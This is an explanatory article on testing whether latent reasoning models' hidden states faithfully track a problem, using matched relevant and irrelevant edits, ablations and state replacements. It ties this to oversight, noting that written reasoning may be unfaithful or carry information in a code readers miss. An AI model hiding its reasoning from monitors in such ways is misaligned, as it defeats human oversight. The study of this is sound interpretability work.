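# Testing whether a model's hidden reasoning follows the problem by editing relevant and irrelevant parts of the question

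## Hidden reasoning and the two kinds of edit

A language model can work through a problem in several steps without writing any of them down. The intermediate work then exists only as long lists of numbers inside the model, so nobody can check it by reading. One way to study it is to edit a fact the solution needs, separately edit a detail the solution does not need, and compare how much the numbers change each time. If the hidden reasoning follows the problem, editing the needed fact should change the numbers much more.

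This matters in practice for safety, because people who oversee AI systems often read a model's written reasoning for signs of error or misbehaviour, and some newer models produce no such text. Most of the directly relevant experiments date from 2025 and 2026 and use open models much smaller than commercial systems.

### Two places for unwritten reasoning

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an older open model used in many of these experiments, each vector has 768 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and one trip through the stack is called a forward pass. Each layer updates the vector at every position, using the vectors at that position and earlier ones. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. After the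 last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state *h* at the latest position by a matrix *W* and converts the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token, softmax(*Wh*). It then adds a token to the text and repeats the process.

When a model writes out its steps before answering, researchers call the text a chain of thought. Some reasoning happens within the ordinary forward pass and never appears in that text. For example, when asked "In which country was the author of *Hamlet* born?", a model may reply "England" at once, although the answer depends on an intermediate item, Shakespeare, that it never writes. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) reports that Yang and colleagues built a set of such two-hop questions in 2024 and could recover the intermediate item from the hidden states. Such hidden reasoning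 is possible in any language model, including one that also writes at length.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, goes further and argues that researchers should by default study the path of hidden states ahead of the written text. Wang also considers a third candidate, the amount of sequential computation. On some tasks, meaningless filler tokens preserve much of the benefit of written steps, so extra positions can help a model even when they hold nothing like a reasoning step. Wang presents putting hidden states first as a working hypothesis that depends on the task, which seems about right given such mixed evidence.

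A latent reasoning model is trained to do its intermediate steps in hidden states, called latent states, which it feeds back to itself as input instead of writing the steps in words. Researchers usually test Hao and colleagues' method, Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), and a later one called CODI. Both are easiest to understand through the problems that researchers train them on.

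### ProsQA and GSM8K

Hao and colleagues created ProsQA, a set of two-choice questions about invented categories. One question includes the statements "Tom is a terpus", "Every terpus is a brimpus" and "Every brimpus is a lempus" among many others, and asks whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. These three statements form a path from Tom to lempus, and no path leads from Tom to scrompus. Because the words are invented, a model can't use general knowledge to answer. On average, a question has 23 names and categories with 36 links between them, and the shortest correct path takes 3.8 steps, so most of the links are distractions.

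*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) presents GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 school mathematics problems commissioned from human writers. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) uses an example in which Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 minutes for a sudoku, and the question is how long she spends solving 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus over a weekend. The steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70.

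### How Coconut and CODI work

Coconut removes the written steps gradually. Training starts with ordinary worked solutions, from which the model learns to write all three statements about Tom and then the answer. The next stage replaces the first statement, "Tom is a terpus", with one latent state. The following two stages replace the second and third statements in the same way, leaving only latent states between the question and the answer. In general, stage *k* replaces the first *k* written steps with *k* × *c* latent states. Hao and colleagues set *c* to 1 for ProsQA and 2 for GSM8K, and the finished model uses six latent states in both cases.

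At every stage, Hao and colleagues score the model only on the text after the latent states, which consists of the remaining reasoning steps and the answer. The training signal passes back from that text through the latent states and adjusts how the model computes them. They stress that this objective rewards whatever helps predict the later text and doesn't require a latent state to encode the step it replaced.

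The user gives the trained model the question, followed by a marker token that opens the latent phase. The model computes its final-layer hidden state at that position and, without choosing a word, uses that state directly as the input for the next position. It does this six times. A closing marker then switches the model back to ordinary text, and it writes the answer.

CODI has no gradual schedule. In Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, a single model learns two tasks side by side:

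- As teacher, it receives the question and learns to write the worked solution and the answer.
- As student, it receives the same question, produces six latent states and learns to write the answer alone.

A third training term ties the tasks together. Just before the answer, both versions reach the same token, the colon in "The answer is:". Training pushes the student's hidden states at the colon towards the teacher's, layer by layer, by shrinking the absolute difference between them. The teacher's values count as fixed targets here, so only the student moves. The whole objective is a weighted sum:

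total loss = α × teacher loss + β × student loss + γ × difference at the colon

Shen and colleagues leave the last written step out of the teacher's solutions. If a solution included "30 + 40 = 70", the teacher could copy 70 straight to the answer, and its hidden state at the colon would hold little of the reasoning. At run time CODI works much like Coconut, with six latent states between an opening and a closing marker, except that each latent state passes through a small two-layer network before it re-enters the model.

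The methods work, at least by the usual measure, accuracy. On GSM8K with GPT-2, Shen and colleagues report 43.7% correct for CODI, against 44.1% for a model that writes its steps and 19.1% for one that answers directly. Coconut's strength is ProsQA, where Hao and colleagues report 97.0%, against 77.5% for written steps. Later experiments mostly use GPT-2 and a Llama model with about one billion parameters, though *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) adds a Qwen model with four billion.

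Coconut supervises the text that comes after the latent states, and CODI supervises the answer and the colon before it. Neither method trains the latent states towards any particular content, so whether they follow the problem has to be tested for each trained model.

### What "faithful" means when there is no text

Written reasoning is faithful to the extent that its steps match the process that produced the answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because a yes-or-no standard may be impossible to meet. Later measurements support this view. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted mistakes into models' written steps, or paraphrased the steps, and checked whether the answer changed. The models relied heavily on the written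 steps for some tasks and mostly ignored them for others. A 2026 comparison of 12 open models by Young found faithfulness scores from 39.7% to 89.9% (cited in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, 2026).

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists three ways written reasoning can fail: the text may justify an answer the model had already reached, it may merely give the model room to compute, or it may carry information in a code that readers miss. Each is a gap between the text and the model's computation. A latent reasoning model produces no such text, so there is no stated reasoning to compare with its computation.

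Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, therefore ask whether a latent reasoning model's predictions follow the reasoning path that the problem requires, and how the latent states contribute to the answer. The property in question can be called faithful dependence, meaning that the states carry the information the solution needs and the model computes its answer from them. Both conditions are necessary because the states could hold a perfect record of the problem while the model computes its answer from something else.

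The missing text also changes how a tester chooses what to edit. When a model writes out its chain of thought, the tester can use that text to choose the edit. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models for self-consistency, describes a test that finds the factors described as decisive in a model's reasoning, changes them in the prompt, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. When the reasoning is in latent states, the tester has to work out from the problem itself which facts matter. These experiments therefore tend to use arithmetic and category puzzles, where the required steps are known in advance.

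### The two edits

Suppose the problem about Carmen's puzzles also says that she is 9 years old. Changing the 8 sudokus to 7 makes the second step 5 × 7 = 35 and lowers the answer from 70 to 65. This is a constraint edit, a minimal change to a fact, number or relation that the solution needs. With the 8 sudokus restored, changing Carmen's age from 9 to 8 leaves every step the same, and the answer is still 70. This is an irrelevant edit, a change of similar size and form that alters neither the required steps nor the answer.

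The same pair of edits is easy to make in Tom's question. Both replace one category with the new word "scrompus". Changing "Every brimpus is a lempus" to "Every brimpus is a scrompus" makes Tom a scrompus. Changing "Every shumpus is a timpus" to "Every shumpus is a scrompus" doesn't affect what Tom is, because no path leads from him to shumpus.

The two edits are similar by design. Each hidden state draws on the earlier positions, so almost any edit will disturb the states that come after it. A large disturbance after a constraint edit is hard to interpret without knowing how much an irrelevant edit disturbs the states. The test therefore uses matched edits, which pair a constraint edit with an irrelevant edit of the same question that is alike in length, position and kind of token. Selectivity is how much more the hidden states respond to the constraint edit than to its match.

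Accuracy on the original questions is not enough to show that a model followed the path, because it can answer correctly without doing so. Random guessing scores 50% on ProsQA. Hao and colleagues' GPT-2 model with no intermediate steps scored 76.7%, and a variant that went through Coconut's training schedule without the latent states reached 95.5%, almost the score of Coconut itself. High accuracy on this task therefore does not require latent states. Jin and colleagues also found stretches of training in which accuracy rose while responsiveness to constraint edits fell.

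### Earlier tests that edited the input

Researchers found the same weakness in accuracy scores well before latent reasoning existed. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, suspected that text classifiers were relying on incidental patterns, such as a film's genre when the task was to judge whether a review was favourable. They hired people to rewrite reviews so that the opposite verdict applied, while keeping the text coherent and changing nothing unnecessary. A small neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of originals correctly but only 55.7% of the rewritten ones, not much better than chance. Training the same network on the originals and rewrites together, which they call "counterfactually augmented data", raised those figures to 81.7% and 92.0%. The word "minimal" in the definition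 of a constraint edit keeps their rule against unnecessary changes, because if an editor changes ten things at once, nobody can tell which of them the model responded to.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) turned the idea into a general testing method in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. A contrast set is a group of slightly altered versions of one test question, usually with different correct answers. The strictest score gives credit only if the model gets every version right. Experts wrote contrast sets for ten existing datasets, and models scored up to 25% lower on them than on the original tests. Gardner and colleagues cautioned that a contrast set can reveal that a model fails to follow the task, but passing one does not confirm that the model follows it.

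Both projects concentrated on edits that change the answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a testing method that also includes edits that should leave the answer unchanged. Its invariance tests make edits of this kind, such as swapping one place name for another in a tweet about an airline. Its directional expectation tests make a change with a known effect. For example, adding "You are lame." should not make the tweet's sentiment more positive. Google's commercial sentiment service failed 20.8% of the place-name tests and 34.6% of the tests with added negative phrases. However, CheckList gives each test its own failure rate and does not pair a relevant change with an irrelevant one within a single question.

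### What the hidden states add

CheckList deliberately treats the model as a black box, so that it also works on commercial systems whose internals are closed. But answers are a very coarse measure of how a model responds to an edit, since a two-choice question has only two possible answers. For example, a constraint edit might cut a model's probability for "lempus" from 95% to 55%. The edit has clearly affected the model, but the model still answers "lempus", so the behavioural test records no response. The opposite error can occur when a model is nearly evenly split between the two answers and switches to the correct new one after an edit that barely changed its internal computation.

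Researchers studying written reasoning have made the same complaint. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites Parcalabescu and Frank's remark that existing faithfulness tests measure whether outputs are consistent rather than how the model works inside. Some newer studies therefore record both outputs and internal states. For example, *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts individual written steps and tracks the model's internal states as well as its final prediction.

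Hidden states also show where the response to an edit appears. A tester can identify the layer and latent state and compare them with the structure of the problem, which is impossible from the answer alone. When Carmen's sudokus drop from 8 to 7, a state that holds the sudoku total should change from 40 to 35, while one that holds the crossword total should stay at 30. This comparison does not test the second half of faithful dependence, because a state can change in response to an edit even if the answer does not depend on that state.

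## What a selective response can and cannot show

Suppose the latent states change a lot when a tester changes Carmen's 8 sudokus to 7, but hardly at all when the tester changes her age from 9 to 8. We would expect this result from a model that works out the puzzle times in its latent states, but it could also come from a model whose latent states only store the finished answer, or from one that never uses its latent states. The tester needs further checks to rule out the last two, and it helps to choose those checks before making any edits.

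### Two routes from question to answer

When a latent reasoning model writes its answer, the question is still in its input, so the model can go back to it and skip the latent states. Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?*, describe this arrangement with two functions, which in words are:

latent states = g(question)

answer = f(question, latent states)

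An edit to the question can therefore reach the answer in two ways:

- the latent route: question → latent states → answer
- the direct route: question → answer

Editing the question and recording the latent states tests only g, the link from question to states. Recording the answer as well doesn't show whether the states produce it. Changing 8 sudokus to 7 should change both the states and the answer, even in a model that always takes the direct route from question to answer, because both depend on the question.

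Jin and colleagues run two interventions. In the first, they edit the links in a ProsQA question so that the correct answer changes, and check whether the model's answer changes to match. In the second, they replace all the latent states but keep the question and the model's weights the same. Only the second isolates the latent states' effect on the answer, because it leaves unchanged anything the model can use directly from the question.

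A failed edit test can be more conclusive than a successful one. If a constraint edit leaves the latent states exactly as they were and the model still gives the new correct answer, that answer must have come by the direct route, because f received the same latent states both times. Real states never stay exactly the same, though, and a small change may matter. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) found in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* that the influence of latent states on the output is often concentrated in a few directions, so a change that looks tiny when averaged over a whole state could be large in those directions.

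### Five rivals to faithful dependence

The table gives five other accounts of what the latent states might be doing, with the response each one predicts for Carmen's problem.

| The latent states... | 8 sudokus become 7 | Irrelevant edit | Check that exposes the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| hardly vary between questions | Little change | Little change | Compare the states for unrelated questions before editing anything |
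| copy the whole question | Large change | Equally large change | Use a matched irrelevant edit |
| copy only the numbers | Large change | Little change for a new name, large change for a new age | Change a number the solution does not use |
| hold only the final answer | Large change | Little change | Change the steps but keep the answer |
| track the problem, but the model does not use them | Large change | Little change | Swap the states and see whether the answer changes |

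States that hardly vary can produce a high selectivity score by chance. If a constraint edit moves them by 0.02 and an irrelevant edit moves them by 0.01, the ratio is 2, but both changes may be noise. A tester who reports only the ratio would miss this.

The easiest alternative explanation to rule out is that the hidden states copy the whole question, as long as the relevant and irrelevant edits replace the same number of words. Otherwise, a copy will change more in response to whichever edit replaces more words.

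Copying only the numbers is harder to catch. If the states contain only a list of the problem's numbers, they will barely respond when a tester changes "Carmen" to "Maria" as the irrelevant edit, and the tester may wrongly conclude that they follow the arithmetic. Changing Carmen's age catches this, because the age is a number that the solution never uses.

Latent states that hold only the answer also pass the test of editing the age. They change when the answer changes from 70 to 65 and stay the same when the answer does, so they are perfectly selective. In that case, the model would have done its reasoning earlier, in the ordinary forward pass over the question, and then used the latent states to store the answer. To detect this, the tester needs a version of the question with different steps but the same answer. For example, 2 crosswords and 10 sudokus also take 70 minutes, but the subtotals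 change from 30 and 40 to 20 and 50.

Editing the question cannot test the last alternative explanation, that the model doesn't use the hidden states, because the states respond correctly whether or not it does. Testing this requires intervening on the states themselves, for example by swapping them.

These accounts can also be partly true. A latent state might hold the answer along with a copy of some numbers, and a model might use its states on one kind of problem and ignore them on another.

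### Readable states that the model does not need

A model may not use its latent states. Aswal and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with Coconut and CODI on ProsQA and GSM8K, then removed the latent states at test time. On ProsQA, Coconut's accuracy went from 98.0% to 97.8%, and CODI scored 80.0% either way. The states clearly mattered on GSM8K, where Coconut fell from 35.7% to 7.7% and CODI from 41.8% to 25.6%, though CODI still kept about three fifths of its accuracy.

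Removing the latent states is a slightly unfair test, since a model might fall back on the question only when those states are missing. Aswal and colleagues also gave each model a question with a different answer and restored hidden states recorded on the original question. On ProsQA, restoring the latent states recovered none of the original output, while restoring the states at the question's positions recovered much of it. On GSM8K, restoring all the latent states together gave the strongest recovery for both Coconut and CODI, even though the model was still given the changed question. Models trained with the same two methods therefore rely on different hidden states for different tasks.

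Hao and colleagues had interpreted Coconut's latent states as a breadth-first search, which follows every link from the starting point one level at a time. Aswal and colleagues looked for this on ProsQA by measuring how much probability the model gave to each candidate category after one or two latent states. They found the same pattern, with the probability of categories on the way to the correct answer rising from one state to the next. But the pattern also appeared in a control model trained on Coconut's schedule without feedback, with fixed learned tokens in place of the latent states. Anyone who looked only at the probabilities would have concluded that Coconut was solving the problem in its latent states, even though it could answer just as well without them.

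In the arithmetic results too, states with sensible content may contribute little to the answer. The same control model produced more readable intermediate results than CODI overall, but scored only 26.4% on GSM8K, compared with CODI's 41.8%. Aswal and colleagues argue that a model can use such states to varying degrees and that a tester should measure how much it uses them, which fits these results better than a verdict of "used" or "not used".

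### Irrelevant details in a faithful state

Imperfect selectivity doesn't refute faithful dependence either. A model may have to represent a detail in order to work out that it is irrelevant.

Suppose Tom's question also includes "Tom is a yumpus" and "Every yumpus is a zumpus", and nothing follows from being a zumpus. A model that searches outward from Tom has to follow this branch to find that it is a dead end. If a tester changes "zumpus" to another category, the model's latent states should change even though the answer does not. The edit is irrelevant by definition, but the model responds to it because it is searching properly. Editing a statement about a category that Tom never reaches should disturb the search less, so it is a fairer test.

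The model might likewise carry Carmen's age in an early latent state and drop it later, once it has used the question about time to determine what is relevant. A response that fades over successive latent states would fit this explanation. If the response stays at full strength until the model answers, it looks more like copying, though it could also reflect leftover information that the model ignores.

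Researchers do not agree on whether a good latent state should drop irrelevant details. Yuan and colleagues argue that one should be able to recover the question from a faithful latent state, since a state that has lost part of the question may have lost a constraint. Their method has the model try to reconstruct each question from its latent states, and adjusts a small set of temporary weights to improve the reconstruction. The model then answers the original question with the adjusted weights. Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, scored 73.3% on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest with this method, compared with 56.7% with a method that passes latent states along without checking them.

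By this standard, a state should change when Carmen's age changes, because nobody could reconstruct her age from a state that ignored it. A state that copied the whole question would pass perfectly. Yuan and colleagues accept that reconstruction is not sufficient for correct reasoning and treat it only as a check. The accuracy gain doesn't settle whether the state reflects correct reasoning, because the model can still read the question when it answers.

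### A formal definition of a valid latent state

In *Formalizing Latent Thoughts*, Seddik and Fard (2026) say a model's latent state should leave out irrelevant details. In their example, the input mentions that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* around 1600 and then asks whether 13 is prime. If the model's output deals only with 13, its latent state should not encode the remark about Shakespeare.

They state this as a general definition. Let *x* be the question, *u* the part of the output written so far, *v* the rest of the output, and *T* the state computed from *x* and *u*. The set of states is valid if it meets two conditions:

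- **Substitution:** P(*v* | *x*, *u*) = P(*v* | *x*, *T*). Putting the state in place of the written text leaves the probabilities for the rest of the output unchanged.
- **One-to-one correspondence:** two questions have the same state if and only if they give the same probabilities over outputs. Two completed outputs have the same state if and only if they mean the same thing.

The correspondence condition requires perfect selectivity, meaning that an edit must change the state if and only if it changes the output probabilities. This is less strict for a real model than it sounds, because almost any edit shifts the probabilities a little. If changing Carmen's age moves the probability of "70" from 95% to 94%, the condition requires the state to change too.

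Seddik and Fard then prove that validity is equivalent to four properties, given a finite set of questions and some conditions on the thresholds. *X*, *T* and *Y* are the question, state and output, treated as random variables, and I(*A*; *B*) is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other.

- **Causality:** the substitution equation holds for every way of splitting an output into *u* and *v*.
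- **Minimality:** among all states with I(*T*; *Y*) ≥ I₀, where I₀ is a required amount of information about the output, *T* has the smallest I(*X*; *T*). It keeps what predicts the output and as little else about the question as possible.
- **Separability:** if two inputs, or two completed outputs, lead to different meanings, some linear map φ of limited size keeps their states apart, so that the distance between φ(*T*₁) and φ(*T*₂) exceeds a margin δ.
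- **Stability:** outputs that mean the same have approximately the same state, *T*₁ ≈ *T*₂, and some function *q* recovers from the question's state the probability of every possible meaning of the output.

"Causality" is weaker here than it sounds, because the question *x* appears on both sides of the substitution equation. A model could satisfy the equation by ignoring its latent states and working everything out from *x*. Seddik and Fard therefore require, in their experiments, that a state do better than both a random vector and a state taken from another question.

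A state can also satisfy the definition while holding only the answer and no trace of the steps. If the model writes nothing except the answer, two questions with the same answer probabilities must share a state, even when one requires computing 30 + 40 and the other 20 + 50.

### The input hash

A list of four properties would be redundant if three of them implied the fourth. To show that none of them is redundant, Seddik and Fard build an imaginary model that has all four. Its state is a list of probabilities, one for each possible meaning of the output, and the model writes its output from that list alone. They then alter the state in four different ways, each of which breaks one property and leaves the other three intact:

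- They swap two entries in the stored list, while the model goes on reading lists in the old order. All the information is still there, but putting the stored list back into the model gives the wrong probabilities, so causality fails.
- They append a code that identifies the exact question, which the model ignores. The state now holds more about the question than it needs, so minimality fails. They call this the "input hash".
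- They give every completed output the same state, so separability fails.
- They append a number that records whether the output ends with a space. Two outputs with the same meaning can now have very different states, so stability fails.

Since each altered model keeps three properties and lacks the fourth, no three can imply the remaining one.

The input hash also shows that a state can respond to irrelevant edits even when the answer depends on the state exactly as it should. Take two versions of Carmen's problem that differ only in her age and give the same output probabilities. The first part of the state, from which the model computes its answer, is identical for both, but the identifying code differs, so the state as a whole changes. In Seddik and Fard's construction, the code is a list of zeros with a single 1, and changing it moves the state by √2, about 1.41. A constraint edit changes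 both the code and the probabilities and moves the state by less than 2. The response to the constraint edit is therefore less than 1.42 times the response to the age edit, and multiplying the code by a large enough number would bring this ratio arbitrarily close to 1 without changing any answer.

Conversely, the swapped entries show that selectivity is no evidence that the model uses the states. Swapping the same two entries in every list doesn't change the distance between any two lists, so the scrambled states respond to every edit exactly as much as the originals did and get identical selectivity scores. Only putting the states back into the model reveals the difference.

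These are theoretical constructions, and a trained network need not resemble any of them. When Seddik and Fard measured real models on GSM8K, CODI passed the tests for every property except minimality, as did SIM-CoT, a variant of CODI that also trains each latent state on the text of a reasoning step. Methods that feed soft or hidden states back into a model without training the model for this failed on all four properties.

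The minimality result does not show that the states had discarded irrelevant detail. They added almost nothing to the model's ability to reconstruct the question, but they also added little to its ability to predict the output. Seddik and Fard conclude that the model could recover only a small part of either kind of information. Similarly, in the edit test, a weak response to the irrelevant edit means little unless the response to the constraint edit is strong.

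### The Ouro criterion

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, propose a definition of faithfulness that involves changing the model's intermediate states rather than the question. Their Ouro models reason by running the same stack of layers several times, and the hidden states after each pass are the intermediate steps. The researchers call a thinking process faithful if it is "procedurally correct" and "causally coupled to the final answer". They add that if an intermediate state is changed, the final prediction should change accordingly.

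This criterion concerns the link from states to answer, which editing the question cannot isolate. However, Zhu and colleagues write that in their case they "cannot manipulate the latent reasoning process", so they use an observational proxy and check whether the model's answer changes from one pass to the next. They chose Quora Question Pairs, a dataset that asks whether two short questions have the same intent, because many of its cases are ambiguous.

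The 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model's answers after the second and third passes matched on 551 of 1,000 pairs, and those after the second and fourth matched on only 361. Zhu and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the model's answer from its hidden states. Probes on the states from one pass did not reliably predict the answer after the next. But a probe on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning, predicted the eventual answer almost perfectly, and they took this to mean that the written reasoning had little effect. They conclude that a faithful latent process should produce changing answers like Ouro's.

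That seems too strong. The changes do count against the idea that Ouro settles on an answer in the first pass and then carries it along. But an unstable model would also change its answers, and these results don't connect the changes to the content of the questions. On a yes-or-no task, two sets of coin flips would agree about half the time, so agreement as low as 361 suggests that the model leaned towards one label after the second pass and the other after the fourth, perhaps regardless of what the questions were about. The dataset also has no required sequence of steps, so it can't test whether the model follows a correct procedure.

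The two-edit test improves on this proxy because the tester edits the question and knows in advance which edit should matter. It still does not meet the Ouro criterion, which requires changing the intermediate state. Aswal et al. and Jin et al. do this in Coconut-style models by overwriting the latent states.

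## Checking first that the hidden states vary and are used

Matched edits take time to write, and a tester wastes that time if a model's latent states are almost the same for every question, or if the model answers just as well without them. The tester can quickly check for both problems with existing questions, by replacing the whole question and comparing the latent states, and by removing, shortening or overwriting the latent states and comparing the answers.

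### Replacing the whole question

Suppose a tester runs a model on the problem about Carmen's puzzles and then on an unrelated problem about the price of yogurt. Nearly everything in the question has changed, so latent states that hold any information about it should change too. If they stay almost the same, the tester is unlikely to detect a response to a small edit, such as changing 8 sudokus to 7.

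The usual measure is cosine similarity, which for two vectors *a* and *b* is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The tester compares the latent states that two questions produce at the same position in the sequence, because a model may have a typical state for each position whatever the question.

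Researchers have mostly run this check on models that answer questions about images. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, tested three models, Monet, LVR and Mirage, whose latent states are supposed to work like mental images. They gave Monet and LVR 100 questions from five benchmarks, including questions about tables and about text in images, and gave Mirage route-planning puzzles, the task it was built for. Latent states at the same position were very similar across questions, even questions from different benchmarks, and the similarity grew with each further latent state.

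The hidden states for ordinary text and images varied much more from question to question. This comparison matters because a model's hidden states often share a common direction that raises every cosine similarity, so the main measurement has to correct for this.

*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in Monet, LVR and two further models, ILVR and LanteRn. On VisCoT, a set of image questions, the average similarity between latent states for different questions ranged from 0.82 to 0.98. The paper also used a better baseline, the target vectors that these models learn to match. Developers compute these targets from a helper image, such as a close-up of the relevant part of the picture. For LVR, ILVR and LanteRn, the targets for different questions had an average similarity of only 0.22 to 0.60, so the models' own states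 were far more uniform than their targets. Monet's targets had a similarity of 0.96, slightly above the 0.91 for its own states. Monet's high similarity therefore doesn't show that it failed to learn its targets, although it may still leave a tester with little to measure.

Hidden states that are very similar can still carry some information. When Viveiros and colleagues ranked 300 targets by their similarity to each latent sequence, the right target was among the top ten for 5.7% to 10% of questions, compared with 3.3% by chance. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.99 still differ by about 14% of that length. A model could use that difference, so the tester also needs to check what happens to the answers.

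### Cutting the latent steps short

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested whether Coconut and CODI models need all six of their latent states. They inserted the closing marker early, after anywhere from zero to five states, which forces the model to answer at once. For each question they recorded two numbers:

- the first match, the smallest number of latent states that gives the same answer as all six
- the stable match, the smallest number after which the answer no longer changes

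Suppose a model's answers to Carmen's problem were 40, 30, 70, 40, 70, 70 and 70 as the number of latent states rose from zero to six. The first match would be at two states and the stable match at four. Both are measured against the model's own answer with all six states, so they also work on questions it gets wrong.

In a second experiment, Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced each latent state with the average state for that position across many questions. The average keeps what the questions have in common and removes what is specific to any one of them. The table shows both results for ProsQA and for GSM8k-Aug, an expanded version of GSM8K with about 386,000 training problems. It gives the stable match as a share of the six latent states.

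| Model | GSM8k-Aug: stable match | GSM8k-Aug: accuracy change with average states | ProsQA: stable match | ProsQA: accuracy change with average states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 69.0% | −26.0 points | 0.0% | 0.0 points |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 53.6% | −31.5 points | 4.0% | +0.2 points |
| Coconut, Llama | 22.5% | −5.8 points | 0.0% | 0.0 points |
| CODI, Llama | 37.7% | −25.0 points | 0.7% | 0.0 points |

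On ProsQA, the models almost always reached their final answer without any latent states. The results were nearly identical on PrOntoQA, an older set of true-or-false questions about invented categories that generally has fewer distracting paths. On these two tasks, models that write out their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of their written steps before their answers stopped changing.

On GSM8k-Aug, by contrast, using average states reduced the GPT-2 Coconut model's accuracy from about 33% to 7%. The Llama version of Coconut lost much less accuracy, and its answer typically stopped changing after one or two latent states. Even on arithmetic, then, models differ in how much they use these states.

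### Separating the training from the latent states

Coconut's large advantage over direct answering on ProsQA may come from its training on worked solutions, which the direct-answer model does not get. Hao and colleagues' results for a variant without latent states already suggested this.

To separate the effect of training from that of the latent states, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer directly, after written steps, or after latent states. Marker tokens in the input select the mode, and all three modes share the same weights and training data. On ProsQA, the GPT-2 model trained with Coconut scored 94.2% both with and without latent states. Across both category tasks, no model's scores in these two modes differed by more than 0.4 points. The worked solutions therefore seem to account for nearly all of the advantage over direct answering.

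The results on GSM8k-Aug are harder to interpret. Latent states clearly helped only the GPT-2 model trained with CODI, which scored 33.7% with them and 27.8% without. The other three models scored within 2.4 points of their direct-answering accuracy when they used latent states, and direct answering sometimes scored higher. Yet all four models lost accuracy when they had only average states. These findings are compatible because a model can come to depend on latent states for problems that it could have learned to answer directly.

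Training for three modes may also have weakened latent reasoning on arithmetic. The Llama model trained with CODI scored 56.0% when trained only for latent reasoning, but 33.7% in the latent mode of the three-mode version. The corresponding losses on the category tasks were all under four points, so the comparison is fairer there. A tester planning edits needs to know whether the particular trained model uses its states, and early stopping and average states test this more directly than the comparison does.

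### Choosing what to put in place of the states

If replacing a model's hidden states lowers its accuracy, the model may have lost information it needed, or the replacement may just be unlike anything in its training. When Li and colleagues set every latent state in Monet to the same vector, accuracy on V\*, a benchmark about small details in images, went from 82.7% to 83.3%. The benchmark has 191 questions, so the difference is one question. Accuracy on two other image benchmarks fell by 1.0 and 0.7 points.

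Testing only one replacement for the latent states can be misleading, as Mirage's results show. After its second stage of training, Mirage scored 77.0% on the route-planning puzzles, and 76.2% when random noise with the same average and spread replaced its latent states. Setting the states close to zero cut the score to 35.5%, because the model started repeating itself. Someone who tried only near-zero values would have concluded that Mirage relied heavily on its latent states.

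No way of replacing the hidden states is harmless for every model. In Viveiros and colleagues' tests, removing ILVR's latent states cut its accuracy on V\* from 63% to 46%, while replacing them with zeros left it at 65%. For one version of Monet on VisCoT, zeros cut accuracy from 76% to 41%, while removal left it at 78%. On GQA, a set of multi-step image questions, zeros, noise and removal each lowered the same version's accuracy by at least 28 points. But its accuracy fell only 0.4 points when it received states computed from part of an unrelated image, which resembled its usual states but held no useful information about the question.

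Therefore, if accuracy holds after even one uninformative replacement, the model could reach that accuracy without the original content. A drop in accuracy is weaker evidence that the model uses this content unless several replacements cause one, ideally including average states or states from another question. Viveiros and colleagues applied this rule to six trained models on three benchmarks. In all 18 combinations, at least one replacement for the model's latent states caused no significant drop. Two of the benchmarks had fewer than 300 questions, too few to reliably detect a drop of two or three points, so the result on 3,000 VisCoT questions is the most convincing.

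Replacing a model's reasoning with misleading content is a harsher test than replacing it with uninformative content. Li and colleagues built a model that describes its imagined images in words, and its accuracy on V\* fell from 85.9% to 22.5% when they rewrote the descriptions to support a wrong answer. They take this as evidence that the model relies on its text far more than Monet relies on its latent states. That is probably right, but Monet had the easier test, since they replaced its latent states with a vector that contained no information.

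### Both checks on a chess model

In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) ran both checks on a chess model based on Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The model first learned to write a five-part explanation before each move. Coconut-style training then replaced the first two parts with four latent states. Finally, Kshirsagar used reinforcement learning to reward legal and strong moves. The table shows how often the model's moves were legal on 100 test positions.

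| What fills the four latent positions | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own latent states | 48% | 58% |
| One average vector for every board | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of the same length as the average | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing, with the positions removed | 44% | 57% |
| Padding tokens | 39% | 53% |
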